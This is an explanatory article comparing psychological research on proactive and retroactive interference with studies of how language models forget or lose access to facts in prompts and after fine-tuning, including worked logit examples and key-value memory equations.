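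People who had learned only one list recalled 70–80% of it a day later, according to Simply Psychology's *Proactive & Retroactive Interference*. People who had already learned twenty lists recalled only about 20% of the newest one. Underwood concluded that researchers had overestimated the normal rate of forgetting, perhaps by a factor of three, because they kept using the same experienced volunteers. Hermann Ebbinghaus, who published the first forgetting curve in 1885, tested only himself and memorised a great many lists.

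Underwood compared separate experiments, which also differed in other ways. But he and a colleague had already found in 1950 that people recalled a final list less well when more lists came before it. His comparison extended that result to many more lists.

In proactive interference, earlier lists might prevent people from storing the newest one properly, or they might make it harder to retrieve. An experiment with trials lasting only seconds provided a way to find out which. A person hears three consonants, counts backwards to prevent rehearsal, and then tries to recall them. When Lloyd and Margaret Peterson averaged the results of many such trials in 1959, recall fell from almost perfect after three seconds to below 10% after eighteen. Geoffrey Keppel and Underwood then looked at the first few trials separately. People forgot little on the first trial, and a single earlier item was enough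 to make them forget the next one much faster.

In 1963, Delos Wickens and two colleagues ran a series of recall trials and changed the kind of material partway through. Recall fell over the first few trials while people studied one category of three-letter items, then rose almost to its first-trial level when a second category began (Malmberg, Criss and colleagues, 2012). Psychologists call this recovery release from proactive interference. In the version that became standard, people study three fruits on each of the first three trials and three animals on the fourth. They recall much more on the fourth trial than people who get fruits again.

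At first, most researchers thought that the change helped people store the new items. Animals might stand out after a series of fruits, for example, and get more attention. In 1972 the psychologists Gardiner, Craik and Birtwistle devised a test that could separate storage from retrieval. They gave people the names of three games on each of four trials. The first nine were outdoor games and the last three were indoor games. People did not benefit from this change unless someone pointed it out. Their recall improved whether they were told before they studied the last three games or only when they were asked to recall them.

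People received the late hint after they had studied the games, so it could not have affected how well they stored them. It must have helped them retrieve games they had already stored, as the printed category names did in Tulving and Pearlstone's experiment. Cue overload, the principle that a cue becomes less effective as more items are attached to it, would explain the benefit. "Indoor games" applied to only three of the twelve names the person had heard, while "games" applied to all of them.

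By 1981 Wickens had also accepted that release from interference depends on retrieval. Other researchers concluded that both storage and retrieval contribute, and the experiment with games does not rule that out. It does show that, at least over a few seconds, some of the interference comes from people failing to retrieve items they had stored. Underwood's volunteers waited a day, so their forgetting may have had a different mix of causes.

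### Lists in a model's prompt

A language model can use information in its prompt without having learned it in training. Wang and Sun (2025) used this in *Unable to Forget* to give models a version of the proactive interference test. Each prompt contained a stream of updates to 46 categories, mixed together, such as "visual art: Pollock" and later "visual art: Basquiat". At the end, the model had to give the latest value for each category. In the psychologists' notation, this is A–B, A–C, A–D and so on, with up to 400 values for the same cue.

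Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of values per category, $N$:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a - b \log N$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differed between models. Under this pattern, a model's accuracy falls by about the same number of percentage points each time the number of values doubles. Most mid-sized models had perfect accuracy at three values per category and zero at 400, while the largest declined more slowly. With few updates, models that erred typically gave the value that had appeared just before the correct one. As the number of updates grew, they gave much older values, and eventually values that had never been in the prompt.

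Longer prompts might be harder for a model to use regardless of their content, so Wang and Sun kept the prompt the same length and varied how many of the 46 categories they asked about. Llama 4 Maverick, a large model from Meta, was almost always right when asked about two categories but less than 5% accurate when asked about all 46. Neither the prompt's length nor the number of outdated values per category can explain that drop, because both stayed the same. Part of the difficulty may come from answering many questions at once.

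Telling models to forget all earlier updates to a category improved accuracy by less than 10 percentage points when there were 100 values. It also made them more likely to answer with a value from just before the instruction. Asking models to work out where the answer would be did not help, even though they correctly said it would be at the end.

Wang and Sun got better results by making the task appear to end partway through. They inserted a made-up exchange in which a user asked for the current values and received an answer, and then presented the remaining updates as a new request. With 150 values per category, Gemini 2.0 Flash became as accurate as it had been with 30–45 values and no such break. This looks something like release from proactive interference, because the final values were in the prompt either way, and separating them from the earlier ones made them easier to retrieve.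 The improvement was partial, and accuracy still fell as the number of updates grew.

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, tested interference in both directions. Models read a similar stream of updates, with 46 categories and 3 to 300 values for each, and had to give either the first or the latest value for each category. The streams were identical for both tests. Failing to recall the first value counts as retroactive interference, and failing to recall the latest counts as proactive interference.

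Averaged over 39 models, accuracy on first values was 93.9% with three values per category and still 96.0% with 50. It then fell to 72.9% with 100 values, 45.5% with 200 and 24.6% with 300. Accuracy on the latest values started at about the same level, 94%, but ended at only 3%. To compare whole curves, Chattaraj and Raj gave each model a score for each direction, equal to the area under its accuracy curve:

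$$\text{score} = \int_{N=3}^{300} A(N)\, d\left(\log_{10}(N+1)\right)$$

Here $A(N)$ is the percentage of correct answers with $N$ values per category, and the highest possible score is about 188. All 39 models scored higher on first values than on latest ones. The mean difference was 69.5 points, or $d = 1.73$ standard deviations of the differences.

The size of the difference varied widely between models. OpenAI's o1 scored 186.4 on first values and 22.0 on latest ones, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178.4 and 170.3. Some scores are hard to reconcile with the accuracy figures. For example, GPT-5 and o1 have the same first-value score, although GPT-5's accuracy with 300 values was 38% and o1's was 100%. Errors in a few scores would not reverse a difference that appears in all 39 models, but the possibility of such errors makes rankings of particular models doubtful. Neither study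 includes the leading models of late 2026. The nearly equal scores of Claude Opus 4.5 suggest that a large difference is not inevitable.

### Why models show the reverse of the human pattern

Chattaraj and Raj point out that people usually show more retroactive than proactive interference in comparable tests. This is true when the test comes immediately after the second list, but Underwood wrote in his encyclopedia entry on forgetting that the two are about equal after 24 hours, because retroactive interference shrinks with time and proactive interference grows. A model has no comparable delay between reading its prompt and answering, so the immediate human test is the closer match.

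The reversal may come from the models' architecture. All 39 are transformers, the type of network behind most language models, in which attention lets each position in a text draw on the positions before it. The first values can therefore influence far more of the text than the last ones, which appear shortly before the model has to answer. Chattaraj and Raj suggest that this favours the first values, but they did not examine the models' attention to test this.

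The layout of the test may also have made the first values easier to recall. The stream opened with one value for each of the 46 categories, so all the correct first values were together at the beginning. The latest values were scattered among other updates, and a model had to check that no newer value followed each one. The study also had no control condition in which the later text concerned unrelated categories, the equivalent of A–B, C–D, so it is unclear how much of the decline came from competing values and how much from the length of the text.

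Chattaraj and Raj explain the two kinds of failure differently. When models failed to recall first values, they gave no value in 50.8% of cases, which the researchers liken to the original entry being overwritten. Of the errors on latest values, 56.1% were other values from the right category, which suggests competition between values. But such intrusions also made up 46.0% of the errors on first values, so the two patterns of error overlap considerably.

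Overwriting is also an unlikely explanation given how transformers work. In the standard design, each position draws only on earlier ones, so later text can't alter the model's internal states for the first value. The first value is also still in the prompt, so the model must be failing to select or use it. In this respect the prompt test is cleaner than any experiment on people, because the researcher knows that the forgotten item is still available.

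This also suggests why the human pattern might not appear. Psychologists took the greater strength of retroactive interference as a sign of unlearning, in which learning the second list weakens memory of the first. A model reading a prompt can't unlearn the first values. That leaves competition and the model's bias toward some positions, and neither has to favour the newest answer.

The prompt studies can't show what fine-tuning does, because no weights change during the test. Fine-tuning alters the weights and leaves nothing in the prompt for the model to consult. Earlier information can therefore have an advantage in a prompt but still be vulnerable when it is stored in the weights. The studies do show that a model can give an outdated answer even when the correct one is in its prompt, which is a reason not to treat a wrong answer after fine-tuning as proof that the original fact was erased.

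### Is slow learning of unknown facts proactive interference?

Gekhman and colleagues found that models need many more passes through the data to learn unknown facts than to answer questions about known ones. This looks like proactive interference, in which existing knowledge makes new facts harder to learn. People learn more slowly when an old habit conflicts with a new one. John Bergström demonstrated this in 1893, in what was probably the first experiment on interference. He timed people as they sorted 80 cards into piles according to the word or picture on each card, then had them sort the deck again with the piles in different places. The second sort took much longer, and people often put cards where the old piles had been.

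Bergström also had people sort a second deck with different words or pictures. This took almost no longer than the first deck, so neither tiredness nor having learned something before could explain the delay. The old habit interfered only when it gave the wrong place for the same card. An unknown fact about an unfamiliar village is more like a card from the second deck, because the model has not learned another location for that village. Judging by Bergström's result, earlier learning should not slow the model down much.

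A simpler explanation for the slow learning is that the model has to build a new link between subject and answer. People also learn some lists more slowly than others, and Underwood warned against confusing slow learning with forgetting. A list such as CAT, PEN and BUS takes far less practice to learn than RZL, DBQ and HFG. But if people practise until they know both lists equally well, they forget roughly the same amount of each over the next day. Similarly, a model's slow progress on unknown facts does not show that it will recall them poorly once it has learned them.

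Underwood had hoped to show that everyday knowledge causes proactive interference. People forget 15–20% of a single list in a day, even if they have never been in such an experiment before. He reasoned that associations built up over a lifetime might recover after people learned the list and compete with it. Common words have more and stronger associations than rare ones, so people should forget a list faster if it pairs common words in unfamiliar ways. Underwood called the results of such tests "disappointing" because the type of material made little or no difference. Even in people, then, it is hard to show that a large store of general knowledge interferes with a newly learned list.

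The comparison may still hold for some unknown facts. A model that hasn't learned where the village of Benedict is will usually name a place anyway. If it gives a high probability to one wrong county, training has to lower that probability as well as raise Hubbard County's, so the wrong answer acts like an old habit. Proactive interference would predict slower learning in this case than when the model's guesses are spread over many counties, provided that the correct answer started with the same probability in both cases.

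## What lost storage and lost access each predict

Lost storage and lost access produce different results on some measurements and the same results on others, including two that researchers often rely on.

An invented example shows why. A researcher asks a model "Where is Milan?", and the only candidate answers are Italy, Spain, Greece and Poland. The model has been fine-tuned on the locations of invented towns, all in Greece or Poland, so Italy and Spain are never answers in the new data. The first four columns of numbers are made-up logits.

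| | Italy | Spain | Greece | Poland | Model's answer | Probability of Italy | Italy's lead over Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 | Italy | 83% | +2 |
| Access lost | 6 | 4 | 7 | 6 | Greece | 21% | +2 |
| Storage lost | 3.5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | Spain | 29% | −0.5 |
| Storage partly lost | 4.5 | 4 | 5 | 2 | Greece | 30% | +0.5 |

When the model has lost only access, fine-tuning has added 4 to the scores of both new answers. Italy still leads Spain by as much as before, and subtracting the 4 restores the right answer. When the model has lost storage, the scores for Greece and Poland have not changed, so there is no added amount to subtract, but Italy's score has dropped below even Spain's. In the last row, Italy's score has dropped by 1.5 and Greece's has risen by 2.

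In this example, the probability of the right answer is a poor guide to whether the fact is lost. It is lower when the fact is intact (21%) than when it is lost (29%), because the two new answers take up so much of the total probability. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi judged how strongly a model held a fact by how many of 50 randomly generated answers were right. That was reasonable before fine-tuning, when there were no newly trained answers to compete with the right one. After fine-tuning, their method would give about 10 correct answers for the intact fact and 14 for the lost one.

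Italy's own logit can mislead too. Subtracting 4 from Italy and Spain would give exactly the same probabilities as adding 4 to Greece and Poland, so a fall in Italy's logit means little without an answer like Spain to compare it with. Even that comparison can fail on a single question. Fine-tuning might lower Italy's logit on every question about places, because Italy is a wrong answer for all the invented towns. Milan would then appear lost, although nothing specific to Milan had changed. The researcher has to ask about Madrid and Warsaw as well, to see whether Italy has dropped there too. Palit and colleagues write this comparison as

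$$z_a(t) - z_a(0) = c(t) + v_a(t)$$

where $z_a(t)$ is the set of logits for old fact $a$ after $t$ training steps, $c(t)$ is the average change over old facts of the same kind, and $v_a(t)$ is the remaining change for that fact alone. Lost access of the kind in the table is a change in $c$, and damage to a particular fact is a change in $v_a$.

### Why recognition and relearning are weak evidence

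A model's ability to pick the right answer from a list of options does not necessarily mean that the fact is intact. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on medical multiple-choice questions and then tested them on general trivia. On one set of facts, the share of open questions answered correctly fell from 63.1% to 43.8%, while accuracy on multiple-choice versions barely changed. They concluded that the facts were stored but inaccessible.

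Partial loss of storage would produce the same pattern. In the last row of the table, Italy has lost three quarters of its lead over Spain, but the model would still choose Italy over Spain alone. To answer the open question correctly, the model has to rank Italy above every other possible answer. The models had also just been trained on multiple-choice questions, which may have raised their scores on that format. Chen and colleagues have better evidence from a check without answer options, in which a prompt with four solved examples recovered most of the failed answers they sampled.

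People usually recognise items better than they recall them. Tversky notes in *Encoding Processes in Recognition and Recall* that the typical explanation was that recognition requires less information about the item. If so, a single memory trace could be too weak for recall but strong enough for recognition. Tulving and Pearlstone considered comparisons of the two tests "only partly relevant" to the difference between storage and access. A recognition test shows the person the item, so passing it does not show that the person has stored enough to reproduce the item unaided.

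Faster relearning is open to the same doubt. Groninger and Groninger (1980), in *A comparison of recognition and savings as retrieval measures*, had 35 students learn 20 number–noun pairs, such as 17–QUEEN. Two to four weeks later, the students tried to recall each noun from its number, and then to match all the numbers with all the nouns. They then studied a list in which about half the pairs were old and the rest were new combinations of the same numbers and nouns. Among the pairs that students had neither recalled nor matched correctly, they recalled 38.3% of the old pairs after one study trial, compared with 25.3% of the new combinations.

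Something about the old pairs had therefore survived. Groninger and Groninger proposed that a trace remained but was too weak for either test to detect, and that the extra study trial strengthened it enough for recall. They also suggested that students might have used a linking idea, such as "the gold rush of 1849" for 49–MONEY, and that seeing the pair again brought the idea back. The savings could therefore reflect either damaged storage (a weak trace) or lost access (a forgotten link).

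In the Milan example, a damaged fact can be quicker to relearn than an intact one the model can't access. Suppose one training step on "Milan is in Italy" raises Italy's logit by $0.5(1-p_{\text{Italy}})$ and lowers each wrong answer's by half its own probability. After lost storage, this step puts Italy ahead of Spain, 3.86 to 3.76. After partial loss, it puts Italy ahead of Greece, 4.85 to 4.75. After lost access, Greece stays ahead of Italy, 6.72 to 6.40, because it started further ahead. Real training changes logits only through the weights, and might quickly undo a change that all the facts share. But how fast a model relearns a fact depends partly on how far the right answer has fallen behind, whatever the cause.

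### Predictions that separate the explanations

Recovery without re-exposure is much harder to explain if the fact is gone. More training on invented towns can't rebuild a lost link between Milan and Italy, but it might lower the scores for Greece and Poland again and let Italy return to first place. Palit and colleagues observed such a recovery in models that never saw the old facts again. The human counterpart is spontaneous recovery, in which old answers return over time without further study. People may rehearse privately in the meantime, but a researcher controls everything a model trains on. Recovery shows only that enough of the fact has survived for the correct answer to rank first. If Greece fell back to 3 in the last row of the table, the model would answer "Italy" again, but with a lead of 0.5 instead of 2.

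A researcher can also remove the change directly, by averaging it over many facts and subtracting that average from the logits of every old fact. The subtraction adds no information about where Milan is, because it is the same for Madrid and Warsaw. If the right answers return, the information that distinguishes one city from another must have survived. Subtracting Milan's own change instead would restore its answer whether or not the model had lost it. In a small model trained on invented biographies, subtracting the average brought back nearly all the old facts. Nobody can do the same to a person's memory. The nearest equivalent is a reminder that applies to everything the person learned on one occasion and gives away none of the answers. Groninger and Groninger cite a 1979 study by Smith, in which people recalled more when they imagined themselves back in the original learning situation.

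If only access is lost, answers that are absent from the new data should also keep their order. *Inside-Out* (2025) similarly defines a model's knowledge by how the model ranks all the plausible answers to a question, not only by the one it gives. Order alone is too lenient a test because Italy stays ahead of Spain after partial loss, so the test should also measure the size of the lead. The equivalent for people is a recognition test in which all the wrong options come from the first list, so that no new answer competes. A person's choice doesn't show the size of the lead, but an experimenter could estimate it from how confident people are and how often they choose correctly.

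The model's wrong answers provide a rougher version of this test. If the model has lost access to a fact, its wrong answers should come from the new data, such as Greece, whereas lost storage can produce other answers, such as Spain. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), 68.8% of the wrong responses about one group of forgotten facts contained content from a fact the model had learned later. This suggests that later facts compete with earlier ones during recall, but partial loss of storage also leads to such errors.

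Recall of a fact that is stored but out of reach should also depend on the cue, whereas a lost fact should fail under every cue. Researchers use this difference to study people whose brain damage has impaired their knowledge of words and objects. In *The semantic storage loss score*, patients who can't name a picture of an ostrich hear the start of the word, "os", and later have to match the word to a picture. Failing with the cue, and failing on the same items in both tasks, counts as a sign of lost storage. *Disorders of representation and control in semantic cognition* describes patients with the opposite pattern, who benefit greatly from cues and fail on different items at different times. Testing a model's consistency requires rewording the question, because a model that always gives its most probable answer will normally repeat a mistake when the prompt is identical.

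A better cue could also help with a weak trace, so improvement alone doesn't show whether storage or access was lost. But if each memory had just one strength, people should be able to recognise any word they can recall, because recognition is the easier test. In *When is recall higher than recognition?*, people failed to recognise about 10% of the words they had learned. They did better when they had to recall the words from more effective cues, which a single trace strength can't easily explain.

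A model may not store a fact as a single trace. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) found that the same fact depends on different weights in different tasks. Fine-tuning could therefore damage the weights a model uses for open questions but leave intact those it uses for multiple choice. The fact would then be partly lost from storage, even though the model still passed the multiple-choice test perfectly.

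Relearning is more informative with a suitable control. The new combinations in Groninger and Groninger's experiment were a suitable control because students were equally familiar with those numbers and nouns. Nelson had introduced this method in 1971. In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, Zhou (2026) created an equivalent for models, using invented facts such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium". In the control condition, the model read about Myrorak's registry code and about something else whose element was zoridium, but never read that Myrorak's element was zoridium. If the model relearns the original fact faster than it learns the control, some trace of that pairing has survived.

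Such an advantage rules out complete loss, but the trace could still have weakened. Ruling that out would require both facts to start relearning from the same logits. If only their current strength mattered, the model should then learn them equally fast. Zhou could not equalise the starting points without ruining the model, and instead adjusted for the difference statistically. The advantage remained, which favours a surviving trace that the model's current answers don't fully reveal.

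The last prediction is about timing. Recall may fail long before recognition does, but a single, steadily weakening trace would also fail at recall first, because recall is the harder test. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) offer a more specific test based on the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. They trained models on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that left out some of its rules. The models soon stopped using those rules in their output but could still interpret them in their input for much longer. Luo and colleagues attribute the early change to updates that consistently push in one direction, and the later one to random movements that slowly accumulate.

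Consistent updates move the weights a distance of about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps. Random ones largely cancel out, so they move the weights only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The time needed to cover a distance $d$ is therefore

$$t_{\text{consistent}} \sim \frac{d}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{random}} \sim \frac{d^2}{\eta^2}$$

Halving the learning rate should double the time until access fails and quadruple the time until storage fails. If both failures came from steady change to a single memory trace, both times should double. Luo and colleagues found that the two times did change at different rates.

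Experimenters can't halve a person's learning rate as they can a model's. A human counterpart would be a rapid loss of recall that later reverses, together with a much slower loss that does not. The sea slug *Aplysia* may offer a biological parallel. *Transcriptional Analysis of Savings Memory Suggests Forgetting is Due to Retrieval Failure* reports that learning strengthens the animal's synapses and creates new connections, and that the extra strength fades while the new connections last. The paper suggests that these connections hold the memory and the extra strength makes it retrievable, but this is still a hypothesis.

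### Does "stored" have a fixed meaning?

The distinction between lost storage and lost access may be empty if a fact counts as stored whenever some procedure can extract it. No failure would then show that a fact was gone, because another procedure might still succeed. *Forgetting, Reminding, and Remembering* quotes an early discussion of the same problem in amnesia, whether lost memories had been erased or could no longer be revived: "We are not in a position to decide between these two hypotheses." The definition would also count facts the model had never held, since training it on "Milan is in Italy" would "extract" that fact.

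The procedure therefore must not supply the answer. Calderon and colleagues followed this rule in their storage test. They also turned off "thinking", the intermediate text some models write before they answer, because a model might use it to work out the fact from other facts it holds. Even a cue like "os" gives away part of the word, so success with it is weaker evidence of storage. Failure despite such a cue is good evidence of loss.

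Reading a fact from a model's internal states raises the same problem. Researchers do this with a probe, a small classifier trained on those states, and the probe may learn the answers itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposes training the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels, which the model can't have represented. If the probe learns those well too, its success on the real labels is weak evidence about the model. Even a good probe can find information that the model doesn't use, as *Before the Choice* (2026) discusses.

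Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal without referring to any extraction procedure. They ask whether the final weights would be predictably different if the answer had been different. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If the weights would have been just the same had it been founded in 1949, they hold no information about which year is right. Formally, removal is complete when

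$$I(\theta; Y) = 0$$

where $\theta$ stands for the final weights, $Y$ for the answer, and $I$ for their mutual information, the amount that knowing one reveals about the other. The definition applies only to facts that are practically impossible to guess. Milan would be a poor choice, because a model might infer the country from the sound of the name.

This definition leads to a practical test. Deeb and Roger took models already trained with other methods to "unlearn" certain facts, retrained them on some of those facts, and tested them on the rest. They chose the two groups so that knowing one would not help anyone guess the other. For facts from pretraining, the models regained at least 88% of their original accuracy, so most of the information had been hidden rather than removed. The test needs a model that never learned either group as a control, since the same retraining should not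 help that model answer questions about the second group.

The information a procedure supplies can also be measured in bits. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) treats each training answer as a message of $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that answer just before training on it. Suppose a model has apparently forgotten 1,000 unrelated facts, each with eight equally likely answers, so that specifying them all takes 3,000 bits. If training once on other questions, whose answers total 200 bits, makes the model answer all 1,000 correctly, those answers can't have supplied most of the 3,000 bits.

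Donoway and colleagues then subtract the bits the trained model would need for the same number of new examples. The remainder measures what the model has learned that applies beyond the training set. This is useful for general skills, but it is close to zero for random labels, even though a model can memorise them. For arbitrary facts, the total before subtraction is therefore the safer limit.

Mutual information above zero shows that some trace of a fact remains, but not how much of the fact has survived. This definition suggests an experiment that would be impossible with people. A researcher could teach some copies of a model that Myrorak's element is zoridium and others that it is queltrium, then fine-tune them all on the same new facts. If the researcher can still tell from a copy's answers or weights which version it learned, the information is still there. Otherwise, the information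 may be gone, or the researcher's method may have missed it.

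## Overlap between new and old facts as a cause of damage

Milan can share features with the invented towns, such as the kind of name it has. An invented name that resembles those of real cities produces an internal state in the model much like the one a real city's name produces. Training that changes the model's response to the invented name will then also change its response to the real one. In people, too, the harm that new learning does to old memories depends on how similar the two are.

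### Similar cues and similar answers

Osgood (1949), in *The Similarity Paradox in Human Learning*, explained interference by treating the similarity of the cues and the similarity of the answers separately. Most psychology textbooks of the 1940s taught that "the greater the similarity, the greater the interference", but Osgood pointed out that this can't be right as it stands. It implies that ordinary practice should cause more interference than anything else, because each repetition of a pair is almost identical to the last.

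| Cues in the two lists | Answers in the two lists | Effect of the second list on recall of the first |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | Same | Improves it, more so when the cues are more alike |
| Same | Different | Impairs it, less so when the answers are alike |
| Similar | Different | Impairs it, more so when the cues are more alike |

Two of the experiments Osgood reviewed used geometric figures as cues and nonsense syllables as answers. In Hamilton's, the second list kept the syllables but changed the figures, and learning it helped people recall the first list. In Gibson's, the second list changed both, and learning it impaired recall of the first. Both effects shrank as the new figures became less like the old ones, and were close to zero when the figures were unrelated. In these experiments, whether the second list helped or harmed recall depended on whether it kept the same syllables.

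In his own experiment, Osgood varied the answers. People learned to answer "elated" to the letters "c.m.", then learned "high", "left" or "low" for the same letters. All three interfered with the first answer, but answers with a similar meaning interfered less. Osgood combined his rules in a three-dimensional graph that shows transfer and retroactive interference for each combination of cue similarity and answer similarity, as Arnould explains in *transfer and retroaction surface*. Few experiments had varied both kinds of similarity with the same people and materials, so Osgood found it hard to quantify the rules.

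Interference can also slow recall without making it fail. In 1974 the psychologist John R. Anderson had people memorise sentences that placed a person somewhere, such as a hippie in a park. Each person and each place appeared in one, two or three sentences. People then judged as quickly as they could whether they had studied a given sentence. The false sentences recombined the same people and places. Recognising a studied sentence took about 1.1 seconds when its person and place appeared in no other sentence, and about 1.4 seconds when each appeared in three. Psychologists call this the fan effect, after the links that fan out from a concept. The usual explanation is that activation spreads from the concept along all its links, and more slowly when there are more of them.

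The fan effect only slows access to a memory, since people who take longer to recognise a sentence must still have it in memory. It doesn't seem to affect very heavily practised facts, and people don't show it when they can combine the facts into one scene, such as several objects in the same room. A language model can't slow down like this, because it does the same amount of calculation for each token however many facts it has learned about the subject. The nearest equivalent is a correct answer that beats the alternatives by a smaller margin.

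### Why early neural networks forgot so much more

In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen found that the neural networks psychologists were using as models of memory forgot much more abruptly than people do. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes their experiments. One network first learned the 17 sums that add 1 to a number from 1 to 9, in either order, and then the corresponding sums for 2. Its accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of training on the new ones, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth.

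McCloskey and Cohen also gave a network paired lists like those Barnes and Underwood had used in 1959. In the 1959 experiment, people still recalled more than half of the first-list answers after they had learned the second list well. The network lost nearly all the old answers before it got a single new one right. Zucchet and colleagues saw the same order in their language model, which lost facts about people from its earlier training before it had learned much about new people. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found a similarly rapid loss in networks tested on recognition. Further training could also make these networks worse at distinguishing studied items from new ones.

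French attributes the problem to weights shared by all the associations. A network spreads each association over many weights and uses each weight for many associations, which also lets it respond sensibly to inputs it has never seen. French had argued that forgetting depends largely on how much the network's internal patterns overlap, and reduced forgetting by training networks to use only a few units for each input. This worked as long as there were not too many patterns to learn. But a network with such sparse patterns keeps its inputs apart, so it is worse at applying what it learned about one input to another.

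In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that people avoid catastrophic forgetting because they have two learning systems. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, stores new experiences quickly. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, learns slowly as the hippocampus reactivates those experiences among many others. In *Hippocampal and neocortical contributions to memory*, O'Reilly and Norman add that far fewer cells are active at once in the hippocampus than in the neocortex. They say mathematical analyses show that sparser activity reduces the overlap between memories.

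McClelland and colleagues demonstrated the benefit of slow, mixed learning with a network already trained on facts about plants and animals. They taught it that a penguin is a bird that can swim but can't fly. When they trained it on the penguin alone, it began to answer as if other animals could also swim but not fly. Its answers about other birds became much worse, while its answers about fish improved slightly, because fish do swim and don't fly. This matches Osgood's rules, under which a similar cue does harm if its answer is different and helps if the answer is the same. When the researchers mixed the penguin in with the old facts, the network took longer to learn about it, but there was almost no damage to what it had learned before.

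A language model has no separate set of weights for new facts, so fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples resembles training the network on the penguin alone. But having a hippocampus does not guarantee protection, because rats have one and can still seem to lose earlier learning. French describes an experiment in which rats learned to expect food 40 seconds after a trial began, and then after 8 seconds. When the delay returned to 40 seconds, their earlier training did not help them adjust faster, as if the 8-second training had wiped it out. Rats that learned both delays together at the start could later switch between them quickly.

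Overlap can also cause interference in people. In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) taught people and networks one rule-based task and then another, and retested them on the first. When the tasks were similar, both people and networks learned the second more easily but then did worse on the first. Some people gained a lot from what they already knew but showed strong interference, while others gained less and avoided the interference. The tasks used rules, which people can adapt from one task to the next, so the results may not carry over to arbitrary facts.

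Early research also gave a reason to expect little forgetting in a pretrained language model. French reports that McRae and Hetherington eliminated catastrophic interference in later learning by first training networks on random samples from a highly structured set of patterns. The new patterns resembled the old ones and fitted regularities the networks had already learned. But no regularity determines which country an invented town is in, so a resemblance to Milan can suggest the wrong country just as easily as the right one.

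### Invented towns and random codes

Kaplan and colleagues tested whether new facts do more harm when they resemble old ones. They invented town names by splitting real place names into tokens and recombining the pieces, so that Bergamo and Pasadena produced "Bergadena", and discarded any name that belonged to a real place. For comparison, they used random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". They gave each town or code a random real country, with the countries about equally common. The training question was always which country the place was in, so the two kinds of fact differed only in the name.

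They fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model on between 1,000 and 1,000,000 of these facts. In every run, the model learned all the new facts and still answered at least 90% of the known training questions correctly. But the invented names lowered its accuracy on held-out known facts by several points from its peak even in the smaller runs, and by 39 points when there were a million of them. The random codes never lowered it by more than 4 points.

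Kaplan and colleagues then made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two tokens of each invented name with tokens like those in the codes. Before any fine-tuning, they measured the cosine similarity between the model's internal states for each kind of name and its states for real cities. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. They then fine-tuned the model on 10,000 facts about each kind of name.

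| Name of the new place | Similarity to real cities before fine-tuning | Loss on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random code | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Invented name, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Invented name, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Invented name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The damage increased with cosine similarity at every step across the four kinds of name. The differences in similarity existed before fine-tuning, so the damage can't have caused them. A probe trained to distinguish cities from other things ranked the four kinds in the same order, but this result is less secure because the ranking appeared in only one of two smaller repeats. The order of the cosine similarities held in both.

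The answers in the new facts made almost no difference to the damage. In the runs with a million facts, Kaplan and colleagues replaced the real countries with invented country names or random codes. The model lost 38 to 41 points when the town names were built from real ones, whichever answers they were paired with, and 4 points when random codes replaced the town names. The damage therefore does not depend on real countries being confused with one another.

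These results count against the idea that new facts displace old ones because the model's storage is full. If that were the cause, a million facts about codes should have done about as much damage as a million about towns. The model learned both sets completely, and both used the same countries, but only the facts about towns did much damage.

A selective habit of guessing could explain the difference, though a general one can't, as noted earlier. The model might learn to guess whenever a question names something that looks like a town. That habit would affect its answers about Milan, but it wouldn't develop from training on codes. Overlap would then determine which questions the model guesses on, and its associations between real cities and their countries might still be intact.

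Unlike the invented names, the codes also had a prefix that marked them all as new. In the 1951 experiment on people, learning the second list in a different room protected memory of the first, and the prefix might help a model keep new facts separate in a similar way. But the prefix alone does not explain why damage increased gradually across the four kinds of name. A more serious limitation is that the overlap experiments covered only one small model and one kind of fact.

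### How overlap turns learning into forgetting

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with the simple key-value memory described earlier, in which a grid of weights $W$ holds every fact. Researchers have long known that such memories suffer from interference, especially between related items, as *Perspectives in Memory Research* notes. To answer a question about a subject with key $k$, the memory calculates $Wk$ and compares the result with an output vector $u_y$ for each possible answer $y$. The logit of that answer is

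$$z_y = u_y^{\top} W k$$

For a new fact with answer $a$, one step of the training rule described earlier, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the grid by

$$\Delta W = \eta\,(u_a - \bar{u})\,k_{\text{new}}^{\top}$$

where $\bar{u}$ is the average of all the output vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model gave their answers. To find the effect on an old fact, use the old subject's key with the change in the grid:

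$$\Delta z_y = \underbrace{\eta\,u_y \cdot (u_a - \bar{u})}_{\text{answer term}} \times \underbrace{(k_{\text{new}} \cdot k_{\text{old}})}_{\text{key overlap}}$$

Suppose the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece. The answer term is positive for Greece, so Greece's logit also rises on the question about Milan, in proportion to the overlap between Bergadena's key and Milan's. If the model instead learns that a random code is in Greece, the answer term is equally large, but the logit rises less because the code's key overlaps less with Milan's.

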